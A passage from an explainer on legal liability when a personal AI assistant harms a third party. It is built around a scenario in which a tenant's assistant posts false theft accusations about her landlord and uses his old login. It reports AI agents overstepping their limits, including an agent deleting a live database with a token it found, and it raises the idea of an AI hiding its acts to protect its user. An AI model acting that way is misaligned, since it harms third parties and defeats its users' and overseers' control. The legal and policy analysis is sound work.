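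Cullen O'Keefe doubts that liability for the user would do much to restrain the assistant itself. In *Law-Following AI 4* (2022), he considers a capable AI that wants to benefit its principal and therefore wants to save her from lawsuits. He gives four reasons not to rely on this:

- The AI could protect its principal just as well by hiding what it did.
- Scholars dispute whether vicarious liability applies to AI at all.
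- A human agent would face a lawsuit of their own, so the AI would be under less constraint than a person doing the same job.
- An AI that can work out whether its acts would make its principal liable can already work out whether they are unlawful, so it would be simpler to design it to obey the law directly.

Suppose the landlord has a one-in-ten chance of tracing the false posts to Dana. An assistant trying to protect her money would count the $20,000 she might owe as only $2,000, and it could reduce that further by making the posts harder to trace. An assistant designed not to defame people would gain nothing by hiding their source, because the posts would be just as unlawful.

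O'Keefe's objection is strong if liability is meant to control the assistant, but a court that orders Dana to pay is trying to compensate the landlord and to give people like her a reason to delete old logins and turn on approvals. Neither purpose depends on the assistant caring whether she loses money. O'Keefe agrees that giving principals an incentive to constrain their AIs seems important, though he suspects it will be either ineffective or worse than building AIs that follow the law.

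The law is more lenient with parents than with employers. Under the common law, parents do not automatically pay for harm their child does, but they are liable for their own careless supervision, especially if they knew the child tended to do something dangerous. Most American states also have a statute that makes parents pay for damage their child does on purpose, usually up to a cap. Treating users like parents would leave Dana liable for negligence, perhaps with a modest fixed liability on top. But the landlord could sue a child, as the woman who fell did in the case of the five-year-old and the chair, and cannot sue an AI assistant. The assistant, unlike a child, was also sold by a company that can change its behaviour overnight.

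Traditionally, someone who keeps a wild animal is strictly liable for the injuries it causes, while a dog's owner is strictly liable only if she knew, or had reason to know, that her dog was unusually dangerous. Many states now have stricter statutes for dog bites. If the traditional dog rule applied to assistants, Dana would not be liable on the original facts unless she was negligent. But if she already knew about her former flatmate's gym membership, she would have to pay for a second incident of that kind, however careful she had been since.

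An assistant's past behavior is a worse guide than a dog's, which weakens this otherwise attractive way to divide the cases. The maker can replace the underlying model in an update, so a program that behaved well for a year may behave differently the next day. The rule also concerns physical injuries, so it would have to be extended to cover lost bookings.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, would go further and apply the rule for activities such as blasting, which remain dangerous however carefully people do them. He wrote after an OpenAI agent had broken into the AI company Hugging Face and several other services, which is very different from a tenant using a booking assistant. Courts usually reserve this rule for activities that are not in common use, so it fits personal assistants less well as they become more common. Weil (2026), in *Liability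 Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also wants stronger liability and proposes three changes, all aimed at AI companies.

One reason to concentrate on the companies is economic. Gabison and Xian describe the theory that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. Users may be unable to recognize a dangerous defect in an assistant, or to fix one they recognize. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* similarly asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should really bear all these risks. But the maker cannot know that Dana's accounts include her landlord's old login, and she can remove it in a minute. A negligence rule would expect her to do that without making her liable for every harm the model causes.

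### An amateur's standard of care

If ordinary users pay only for carelessness, courts must decide how much care to expect of them. The standard is objective, so Dana cannot excuse herself by saying she is hopeless with computers. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), England's Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent driver. But in *Wells v Cooper* (1958), where a door handle fitted by a householder came off in a visitor's hand, the same court expected him to show only the skill of a reasonably competent amateur carpenter.

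Setting up an assistant at home seems more like fitting a door handle. A reasonable consumer reads the warnings she is shown and thinks about which accounts she connects. She does not audit the software, and she usually assumes the default settings are safe. Leaving approvals off is only weak evidence against her if they were off by default, but turning them off when they were on by default is much stronger evidence.

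Businesses and professionals owe more care than private users. According to Whittaker, the UK Statement says that a professional may be negligent for using an unsuitable model, not investigating it enough or failing to test its output. A letting agency that ran Dana's assistant for fifty tenants should keep written rules about posting and passwords, and have someone enforce them.

Some private users know more than an ordinary consumer, and American courts take a defendant's extra knowledge into account. Andrew, from the gym case, works in the AI business. The man behind the article about Shambaugh had taken care to protect his own data from his assistant, so he would struggle to argue that he couldn't have understood the danger to other people.

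### Who has $20,000?

A judgment against Dana is worth only what she can pay, and a tenant fighting over a deposit may not have $20,000. In *Nettleship*, Lord Denning openly linked the learner driver's high standard of care to the requirement that drivers carry insurance. People who run AI assistants face no such requirement.

Dana's home or renter's insurance might not help much. A standard American policy covers the policyholder's liability for accidental bodily injury and property damage, so it would probably pay for the burst pipes. Cancelled bookings are neither, and defamation coverage usually requires an optional extension. The policy also excludes harm that the policyholder expected or intended. If the landlord proves that Dana wanted her assistant to attack him, he may win the case but be unable to collect from her insurer, the only party with the money to pay him.

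Businesses buy broader cover, but insurers have begun to restrict it. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A letting agency whose insurer has adopted one could be in much the same position as Dana.

Besides compensating people, insurance could reward care that no court will ever examine. An insurer might charge less to users who keep approvals turned on, as some car insurers do for careful driving, but it would need to estimate the risk. Li says it is unsettled how to price agents, because it is so hard to reconstruct what they did. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, adds that the unpredictable ways models fail make foreseeability and causation difficult for insurers too.

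Dana and the maker could also agree by contract who ultimately bears a loss. Gabison and Xian recommend this, once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable by default. But consumers usually accept whatever terms the company writes. The landlord has not signed the contract, so it does not take away his claim against Dana or the maker.

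## What should the assistant have done with the message?

An assistant cannot be legally negligent, because it owes nobody a duty. But anyone judging Dana or the companies behind her assistant needs some idea of how a well-behaved assistant would have treated her message, to see where hers went wrong. AI companies give the most detailed accounts in the conduct rules they publish for their own models. Security agencies and legal scholars have proposed others.

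### The companies' own rules

OpenAI published the current version of its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 and introduced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It now arranges the rules around five values, with faithfulness to human intent first. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what someone wants. A model should also account for the foreseeable consequences of its actions and consider the circumstances of the people they affect, who would include the landlord.

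Paying more attention to context could help or hurt Dana. An assistant that knows she grumbles about everyone would recognise the message as another grumble, but one that relies on a mistaken note in its memory could infer a wish she never had.

The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which the company has since replaced, includes an example very close to Dana's. When a user is having difficulties with a peer, the assistant can offer advice but should "in no circumstances" message the peer on its own initiative. More generally, it must not pursue goals that its instructions neither state nor logically require. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the new one "philosophically and practically similar", so OpenAI probably still holds this principle.

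Under the 2025 edition, the assistant and its user need a shared understanding of which smaller goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. It must stay within those limits even if going further seems to be in the user's best interest. It should also prefer actions that are easy to reverse and disrupt other people as little as possible. OpenAI added these principles in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), because its models had begun to take actions in the world. The same edition bars a model from acting as an enforcer of law or morality, for example through vigilantism. An assistant that decided for itself to punish the landlord would break this rule, whatever he had done.

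In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Claude should weigh how likely and how severe a harm is, whether it is reversible, and whether the people affected have consented. Anthropic judges unrequested harmful acts more strictly than requested ones, and harm that Claude causes directly more strictly than harm that a person causes with its help. On both counts, cancelling the bookings would be worse than telling Dana how to cancel them. Anthropic also reasons that the best time to pause for a human's approval is just before a destructive act.

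Both companies tell their models to treat instructions in emails, documents and web pages as information. OpenAI's 2025 edition gives such text no authority by default, although a user can delegate some to it. For example, someone who asks for help with software probably wants the assistant to follow the project's own guidelines. If the user might want the assistant to follow such an instruction, but doing so could have serious side effects, the assistant should ask first. Anthropic applies a similar rule to other AIs. If another AI has been given the role of Claude's user, its instructions carry a user's authority, but Claude should treat a request from any other AI only as information to consider.

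Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail at the task rather than work around the rules. An assistant that followed this code would have left Andrew fourth on the gym's waitlist. Microsoft had not used the draft in training at that time.

### Why security agencies want more than good judgment

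These rules rely on a model to recognise a risky act and restrain itself. Security agencies prefer to limit what the model can do in case it doesn't. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's ASD and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents commonly misinterpret ambiguous tasks. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work and never giving them broad or unrestricted access.

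In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company sets up an agent to install software updates and lets it change files anywhere on its devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider has no authority over them. Dana's assistant made a similar mistake when it treated a working password for the old login as permission to use it. The agencies also criticise systems that check permissions only at start-up. Dana shared the login with her assistant in January to arrange her tenancy, and the assistant should not still have had access to it in August.

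The joint guidance was mainly for organisations, but after the gym incident ASD (2026) also addressed individuals. It recommended that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those involving outside services or other users. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, summarises the joint guidance as putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

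Following this advice would have protected the landlord, but it would also rule out much of what people buy assistants to do. Even booking a gym class involves an outside service and other users, and reading someone's email involves sensitive information. A careful user might reasonably accept some of these risks. The advice about approval is easier to follow, because Dana can keep the assistant connected to her accounts and still decide what it sends.

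### Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao proposes a standard of care for developers, called the Reasonable Agent standard. Despite the name, a court would not ask whether the assistant behaved reasonably. It would ask whether the developer had built in four kinds of safeguard:

- **Constraint verification:** before an act that is irreversible, financially material, legally consequential or likely to affect a third party, the assistant describes the act and gets the user's confirmation.
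- **Epistemic transparency:** when a user might rely on its recommendation, the assistant shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- **Runtime grounding:** during a long task, the software checks that the assistant is still pursuing what the user asked for. It might require the user to renew permissions, limit the number of tool requests, or verify sources before the assistant makes a factual claim.
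- **Forensic logging:** whoever controls the records keeps prompts, tool requests, approvals and permissions in a form that shows any tampering.

In Dana's case, the first safeguard would have stopped the assistant before it posted anything. The second might have revealed that there was no evidence that the landlord was a thief, and the third would have required some. The fourth would help a court find out whether the assistant had acted on her outburst, a standing instruction or something it had read online.

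Yao observes that products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already ask for approval before certain commands or network connections. But these controls deal with technical risk, and a technically trivial act can be legally serious. The controls would treat posting a false accusation of theft much the same as posting a restaurant review. An assistant that runs on a timer is another problem, because a user who approved its permissions at set-up may have no idea what it will be doing months later.

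Users can choose to receive fewer requests for confirmation, and Yao would count an informed choice to do so against them. But permission to "send replies autonomously" does not cover inventing and sending defamatory claims, so Yao would still treat the design as defective unless the software had used specific warnings, narrower permissions or a fresh check before such an act.

The standard is attractive partly because a court can check a product for these four features without deciding whether a language model's output was reasonable. But a developer could include all four and still sell an assistant that badly misreads people. The trigger for confirmation is also too broad if taken literally, since nearly every email affects a third party. Courts would have to decide which effects are serious enough to require confirmation, and that brings back some of the judgments about reasonableness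 that Yao hoped to avoid.

### An assistant that obeys the law

All these safeguards work badly if the user confirms a harmful act. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that AI agents should serve their principals loyally but refuse to break the law for them. O'Keefe had doubted in an earlier essay that users' liability would restrain their assistants. Under the 2025 proposal, the law would place duties directly on the agents, even without treating them as full legal persons. O'Keefe and colleagues make the case chiefly for high-stakes settings such as government, and for central parts of constitutional and criminal law.

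They reject the older assumption that engineers would have to translate laws into computer code, because language models can already read and reason about legal texts. The proposal also fits the agency-law rule, noted by Riedl and Desai (2025) in *AI Agents and the Law*, that a principal's authority never overrides the law. Riedl and Desai add that training already makes many models refuse harmful requests, though a determined user can obtain a model without this training and run it privately.

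Dana's assistant cannot always tell what the law requires. Even a lawyer could not be sure whether using the landlord's old login is a crime. The assistant also cannot be sure who is asking. If Dana falsely says that the landlord wants her to cancel his bookings, the request looks lawful.

These objections are stronger for some acts than for others. Publishing an accusation of theft that the speaker knows to be false is unlawful whoever does it, so the assistant can refuse without checking who is asking. The landlord is entitled to cancel bookings but Dana is not, so for that request the assistant could ask for evidence of his consent or leave the cancellation to him. Requiring the assistant to refuse clearly unlawful acts and ask about doubtful ones would be workable even if it sometimes got the law wrong.

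But Dana did not order anything unlawful. Her assistant's first mistake was to treat her remark as an assignment. A law-following assistant could make the same mistake and then choose a lawful way to hurt the landlord, such as posting something true but humiliating about his divorce. Riedl and Desai expected harmful accidents to become less likely, because the training that makes models better at following instructions also helps them infer what a user left out. The article about Shambaugh, the gym cancellation, and the rate at which assistants overstepped in later tests are reasons to be cautious about that prediction.

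### How a careful assistant would handle Dana's message

The assistant should first consider that Dana may want nothing done. She has stated no task, and OpenAI's 2025 edition tells models to be cautious about irreversible harm when a user's goals are unclear. It also tells them to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. A tenant who has lost her deposit probably wants some sympathy and her money back. A good reply would acknowledge her anger and ask whether she wants help recovering the deposit.

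The assistant could then stop. If Dana doesn't answer its offer, it should not return to the matter the next time its timer starts it, because she hasn't given it a task. It should be equally careful about what it saves to memory. It could accurately record that Dana is in a dispute about a deposit, but not that she wants revenge on her landlord, which is a guess that could influence its behaviour for months.

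If she accepts the offer, some acts need more care than others:

| Possible act | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Read the tenancy agreement in Dana's files | Go ahead, since this fits the task and affects nobody else |
| Draft a letter demanding the deposit | Write it and show it to her |
| Send the letter | Ask first, because it could affect a later legal claim |
| Post a truthful review | Check the facts with her, show her the exact words and ask |
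| Accuse him of theft without evidence | Refuse, and offer to describe what happened accurately |
| Use his old login | Leave it alone, and suggest that she delete it |

The assistant needs to stop before logging in. If it tries the password, opens the booking page and only then asks whether to cancel, it may already have accessed the account unlawfully.

Suppose Dana now says plainly that she wants the bookings cancelled. The assistant should decline, tell her why, and suggest a lawful route such as a small-claims court. It should not report her to the landlord or the police, because OpenAI's ban on AI assistants enforcing the law covers whistleblowing as well as vigilantism.

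If the assistant has already posted the accusations, it should stop and tell Dana exactly what it has done. Taking the posts down would limit the harm, but the assistant should save a copy first and should not alter the log. Even a prompt report may come too late to repair the harm, as it did in the gym case.

The theft accusation and the login are easy cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's rules are also easy, with so many reasons for one answer that they teach little about difficult situations. The truthful review is harder because Dana may be glad to have it posted tonight but regret it tomorrow if it turns out the landlord was about to offer her the money. An assistant could mention that risk once and then respect her decision.

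### When asking too often makes things worse

Approving every action would take far more of Dana's time and could make each approval less useful. OpenAI's 2025 edition warns that repeated requests to approve trivial actions can teach users to approve everything automatically. Yao says researchers still need to test how well confirmations work with real users.

Suppose, as an invented example, that Dana properly reads nine in ten requests when she gets two a week, but only one in ten when she gets sixty a day. If the assistant asks about everything, she has a 10% chance of catching a dangerous act. If it asks only about acts that it classes as risky, her chance is 90% multiplied by *f*, the proportion of dangerous acts that it classes correctly. Asking selectively is then safer whenever

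0.9 × *f* > 0.1

or, in other words, whenever the assistant recognises more than about 11% of dangerous acts. The figures are guesses, but they show that a rather poor filter can protect people better than constant requests, if constant requests make users stop reading.

Leaving the filtering entirely to the model that misread Dana would be unwise. The software can require approval for every public post and every new login, however the model classifies them. OpenAI took a similar approach with ChatGPT Wallet, which it announced in November 2026 in *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes. Before the agent pays for anything, the user reviews the seller, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan.

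This treatment suits a payment because the user can learn nearly everything she needs to know from a few facts. But the danger of a post lies in what it says, and Dana would learn almost nothing from a request to "allow the browser to submit a form". The software should show her the full text, where it will appear and whose name will be on it.

One agreement made in advance can replace many small requests. In OpenAI's 2025 edition, an assistant planning a business trip to London proposes dates, a hotel area and a $4,000 budget, and starts booking once the user agrees. Dana could likewise agree that, for thirty days, her assistant may write to the landlord and spend up to $50 on filing a claim, but may not post anything publicly. The agreement would also give a court a much clearer record of her wishes than one angry sentence.

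The log needs to show which message or document prompted each step and whether anyone approved it. An entry showing only that Dana's account posted an accusation would be misleading. ASD and its partners describe a similar problem, in which an attacker acts through a company's trusted agent, so the records look legitimate and nobody notices for some time. A detailed log would also preserve every bitter thing Dana typed in private, and the landlord's lawyers might ask to see it. The company therefore has a reason to limit who can read the log and how long it keeps it, but deleting records too soon may destroy the evidence that would have cleared her.

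### Can published rules prove that someone was careful?

Publishing sensible rules shows that a company thought about the danger, but not that its product follows them. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new rules. It made a similar admission in the 2025 edition. This candour is welcome, but the landlord could use it to argue that the company knew its model might overstep and should have added a safeguard that did not depend on the model's judgment.

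American courts often let a jury consider a company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires. They generally do not treat those rules as the legal standard, partly because that would punish companies for setting strict rules for themselves. So the landlord would not win merely by showing that the assistant broke OpenAI's rule against contacting people uninvited. A company also would not escape liability merely because its rules matched everyone else's. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that they would have known about from radio forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Learned Hand still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

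The security agencies' guidance may help the landlord more on foreseeability. It is not binding, but after May 2026 a company would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected an agent to misread an ambiguous request. The guidance is weaker evidence against Dana, because few tenants read advice written for government departments and large organisations.

The date of the harm also affects which rules a court would consider. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in August 2026 and again at the end of October. If Dana's assistant attacked the landlord in September, a court would compare its behaviour with the August version. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence would generally prevent the landlord from using safety improvements made in October to prove that the company had been negligent in September. The rule is meant to let companies fix a problem without creating evidence against themselves.

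## When is the company behind the assistant at fault?

Like Dana, a company that makes AI assistants can be careless, for example by releasing a model it has barely tested, ignoring reports of earlier accidents or leaving out a safeguard that its competitors use. The landlord could sue it for negligence on any of those grounds. He might also rely on product liability, the law on harm from defective goods, which in its strictest form does not require him to prove that anybody was careless. He would still have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused his injury.

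The landlord would not need to have bought anything to have a claim against the company. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car with an allegedly faulty drive shaft swerved into oncoming traffic, and people in another car sued the manufacturer. California's Supreme Court held that strict liability protects bystanders too, because they deserve at least as much protection as buyers, who can inspect a car before choosing it. The landlord is in a similar position to those bystanders because he did not choose Dana's assistant.

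### Whether software is a product

The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability defines a product mainly as a tangible object, but allows other things to count if people distribute and use them in a similar way. A subscription to an assistant doesn't fit this definition neatly, since the model runs on the company's computers and Dana never owns a copy. But the company supplies the same design to every customer, as a carmaker does, so one bad design choice can hurt many people.

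The best-known American ruling on this is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had been using the company's Character.AI chatbot. A federal court in Florida dismissed part of her case and let the rest proceed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the court was willing to treat the app as a product because her claims concerned its design, not the ideas it expressed. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's commentary, says the surviving claims rested on allegations about the chatbot's design and humanlike features, what was foreseeable, and each defendant's role. The court also let Garcia pursue claims against Google as the alleged supplier of a component.

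The order decided much less than some headlines suggested. At this stage, a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. The court did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused the death. It also declined to hold, at that point, that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the US Constitution. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered the evidence. Bexis (2025), on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies, noted that no court had yet decided liability in any of the chatbot cases.

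*Garcia* still suggests that the landlord should base his claim on the software's ability to publish an accusation without anyone's approval. If he complains instead that the assistant wrote something false, the company may reply that he is attacking words rather than a product.

### Was there a safer design?

Under the 1998 Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. California also lets a claimant win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Although the Restatement's test is labeled "strict liability", it is close to negligence because both compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent.

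The obvious alternative for Dana's assistant is to require her approval before it posts publicly or uses a new login. Using the invented figures from the earlier discussion of Dana's own care, this step would cost each user about $11 of time a year and avoid $300 of expected loss. For a company with a million users, the totals would be about $11 million and $300 million, and the company could spread the cost of building the feature across all of those users.

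The landlord would also want evidence that the alternative works. He could cite tests by Qu and colleagues, in which assistants overstepped least in OpenHands, the software that stops to ask. The company's expert would cite Zhang and colleagues, who found OpenHands hardly better than its rivals. Neither study tested the exact safeguard the landlord needs. A rule that blocks every public post until the user approves it should be easier to defend in court, because it does not rely on the model to detect the danger.

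A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does, and the manufacturer is then liable however careful it was. The landlord might argue that OpenAI's published conduct rules are the intended design, and that an assistant that attacks a third party uninvited departs from them. But the assistant's tendency to misread people looks more like a design flaw than a manufacturing defect, because every customer's assistant runs the same model.

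The landlord may not have to explain what went wrong inside the model. Law professor Anat Lior says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone, without the underlying data. The inference is easiest when no other explanation is plausible. In Dana's case, the company can plausibly argue that she wanted the assistant to do it, so the landlord would still need her messages and the log.

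### Warnings and misuse

A product can also be defective because it lacks a reasonable warning. A company that knows its assistant sometimes acts on complaints could warn users of this at set-up, in words a tired person would understand. To win on this ground, the landlord would have to show that a better warning would have changed what Dana did, perhaps by leading her to turn on approvals.

A warning is a poor substitute for a safer design. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic ignored a clear label and mounted a tire on a wheel of the wrong size, and the tire exploded. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the manufacturer's liability because a safer design was available. This reasoning is even stronger when the victim is a stranger, since the landlord could not have read a warning on Dana's screen.

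The company would probably argue that Dana misused the assistant by venting to it, leaving an old login within its reach or switching off the approval requests. Misuse can usually defeat a claim only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. In *Moran v. Fabergé* (1975), a teenager poured cologne onto a lit candle to scent it, and the flames burned a friend. Maryland's highest court held that it was enough that the manufacturer could foresee cologne coming near a flame, even if it could not foresee that particular act.

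People will complain to a program that invites them to talk to it. OpenAI could hardly call this unforeseeable, because its 2025 rules included an example of a user having difficulties with a peer. Forgotten passwords are also common. Such mistakes are foreseeable, so Dana's would tend to reduce the company's share of the damages rather than eliminate it. If she deliberately tricked the assistant into an attack, the company would have something much closer to a complete defence, because the harm would come mainly from her plan.

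### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or the company's servers. American courts are still debating whether software is a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market on or after 9 December 2026. It does not apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not clearly cover software supplied without a physical object.

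Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, explains that AI providers count as manufacturers under the directive. They are liable without proof of fault when a defective product injures a person, damages their property or destroys data they do not use for work. Injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health. Hennis gives the example of an agent that wrongly merges a company's customer records and deletes one customer's history. The directive would not cover that loss, because the data was for work.

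The landlord would face the same limit. His lost income from the bookings is a purely financial loss, and the directive does not compensate for damage to reputation as such. If the accusations caused him a diagnosed depressive illness, he could claim for that. If an assistant turned off the heating and the pipes burst, a tenant could claim for ruined furniture. The landlord could claim for the building only if he did not use it exclusively for business, for example if he lived in one of the flats.

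For harms that it does cover, the directive makes several parts of the case easier to prove:

- Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the company refuses to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
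- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The court can then presume it.

The company may rebut any of these presumptions, but it would no longer benefit from having a model too complicated for outsiders to explain. An American claimant can also obtain documents before trial but generally will not get the same presumptions.

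Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective also considers its ability to learn after release. A manufacturer generally cannot avoid liability on the ground that a defect appeared after release if an update under its control caused the defect. So if an update made Dana's previously harmless assistant more aggressive, the maker could not rely on the assistant's good behavior when she subscribed.

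Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A firm that builds the code into a commercial product is not exempt, and is responsible for the whole product, including defects in the open-source code.

### When Dana assembles the assistant herself

OpenClaw makes this division difficult. Volunteers wrote the agent software, a company trained the model, and the user connects the two and chooses the permissions. No seller has tested the combination. The harmful act may depend on the model treating a complaint as a task, the software letting it post, and the user having given it an account.

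Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, recommends asking who created each of the conditions that led to the harm and who could reasonably have prevented it. In the PocketOS incident, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete PocketOS's live database in about nine seconds. The agent broke written safety rules that PocketOS had given it. But somebody had left a powerful token where the agent could find it, and the cloud service did not require a second confirmation.

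American law on component suppliers fits this situation reasonably well. A supplier is liable if its component is defective, or if it played a substantial part in fitting the component into the finished product and that made the product defective. A firm that sells bolts is not usually responsible for the design of the machines that use them. The company that trained Dana's model would say that it sold a general-purpose model and did not decide that her assistant could post unsupervised. The landlord would reply that the model itself was defective, because any software built on it would have the same bad judgment.

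A lawsuit against the volunteers is less promising. Strict product liability generally applies to people in the business of supplying products, which volunteers may not be. They could still be negligent, for example if they knew that a default setting exposed strangers to attack and left it on. But there may be dozens of them, in several countries, with little money.

How much the landlord recovers may then depend on whether state law makes the other defendants cover the share of those he cannot trace. Suppose he has a valid claim for $20,000, and a jury assigns 40% of the fault to Dana, 20% to the model's developer and 40% to volunteers he cannot trace. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, he can collect at most $12,000. Under joint and several liability, he can collect the full $20,000 from the developer, which must then try to recover the other parties' shares from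 them. States differ on which rule applies, and many use a mixture.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, proposes a model law that would treat the developer of a leading model as its manufacturer unless someone else has altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Connecting a model to a popular agent program is neither a substantial nor an unforeseeable alteration, since developers sell access to their models for this purpose. The proposal would give the landlord a defendant able to pay damages, but it might also make the developer pay for harm caused by settings it never saw. Dividing the damages according to each party's contribution to the harm would reduce the developer's payment only if the others could pay their shares.

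When a company packages the parts into a product, the customer does not assemble anything. Claw Times mentions two such versions of OpenClaw, one for TECNO's phones and one for Tencent's WeChat. If the product's approval settings are unsafe, the blame belongs far more with the company that chose them than with the volunteers whose code it used.

### What contracts and licences can change

Software companies often try to limit their liability in their terms of service. The terms may exclude any guarantee of performance, cap what the company will pay a dissatisfied customer, or require the customer to cover the company's losses if a third party sues. According to Claw Times, OpenClaw's open-source licence provides the software "as is" and excludes its authors' liability for claims or damages.

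One OpenClaw user, who had spent more than eight hours setting it up, complained that it put invented figures in confidential board documents. He asked its creator, Peter Steinberger, for a refund. The user had paid nothing, and Steinberger jokingly offered to return all of it. That reply was fair between the two of them, because the user had accepted the licence and the loss was his own. Even then, consumer law may override some disclaimers, particularly for personal injury.

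A contract can change the rights of the people who agree to it, but the landlord accepted no terms, so Dana and the software company cannot agree that he has no claim. A clause capping the company's liability at $100 would not limit his damages. But if he won $20,000 from the company, and its terms validly required Dana to cover such losses, the company could ask her for the money. The EU directive goes further and prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to reduce what it owes under the directive to anyone it injures.

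Terms can still matter as evidence. A prominent instruction never to let the assistant post unsupervised would help the company argue that Dana ignored a warning. The same instruction on page thirty of the terms would help much less, especially if the company advertised the product as something to leave running overnight.

Some American proposals would also restrict the liability companies can shift by contract. The Future of Life Institute proposes voiding clauses that pass a leading developer's liability to other businesses. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* reports that a Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would limit what developers can put in user agreements.

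### When a company answers for its AI's words

A company is easiest to hold liable when its AI gives customers information on its behalf. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in his family, and it told him he could apply for the discount after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. As the tribunal described it, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another.

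A German court went further in June 2026 by holding Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. According to Schneier, the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. It treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities" rather than as a list of other people's pages. Schneier warns that if the ruling holds, it could be devastating for the feature.

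American courts have been less receptive so far. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings that the program could be wrong and did not believe the claim. The court also found no proof of negligence or damages.

None of these cases quite fits, because Dana's assistant posted in her name. Air Canada and Google spoke to the public through their own services, whereas readers of the accusations would think Dana had written them. This makes it harder to argue that the company behind the assistant was speaking. But the company also couldn't use the defence that worked for OpenAI in *Walters*, because readers saw no warning that a machine had written the post.

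The site that hosted the accusations could probably rely on Section 230, a 1996 US law that protects online services from liability for information someone else provided. The assistant's maker has a weaker claim to this protection, because if the model made up the accusation that the landlord was a thief, it is hard to say that Dana provided it. Courts have not settled this question.

### The argument in Washington

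The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In October the White House's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. But relying on lawsuits works only if existing law gives victims a claim. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found that legal experts doubt it does, partly because both the developer and the user shape a model's behavior.

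Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, rejects the idea that AI agents escape control and act on a will of their own. On 25 September, he compared agents to tools and said audit trails had shown that supposedly uncontrolled systems were carrying out their instructions. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson does not want new laws until existing ones prove insufficient. The FTC has also opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

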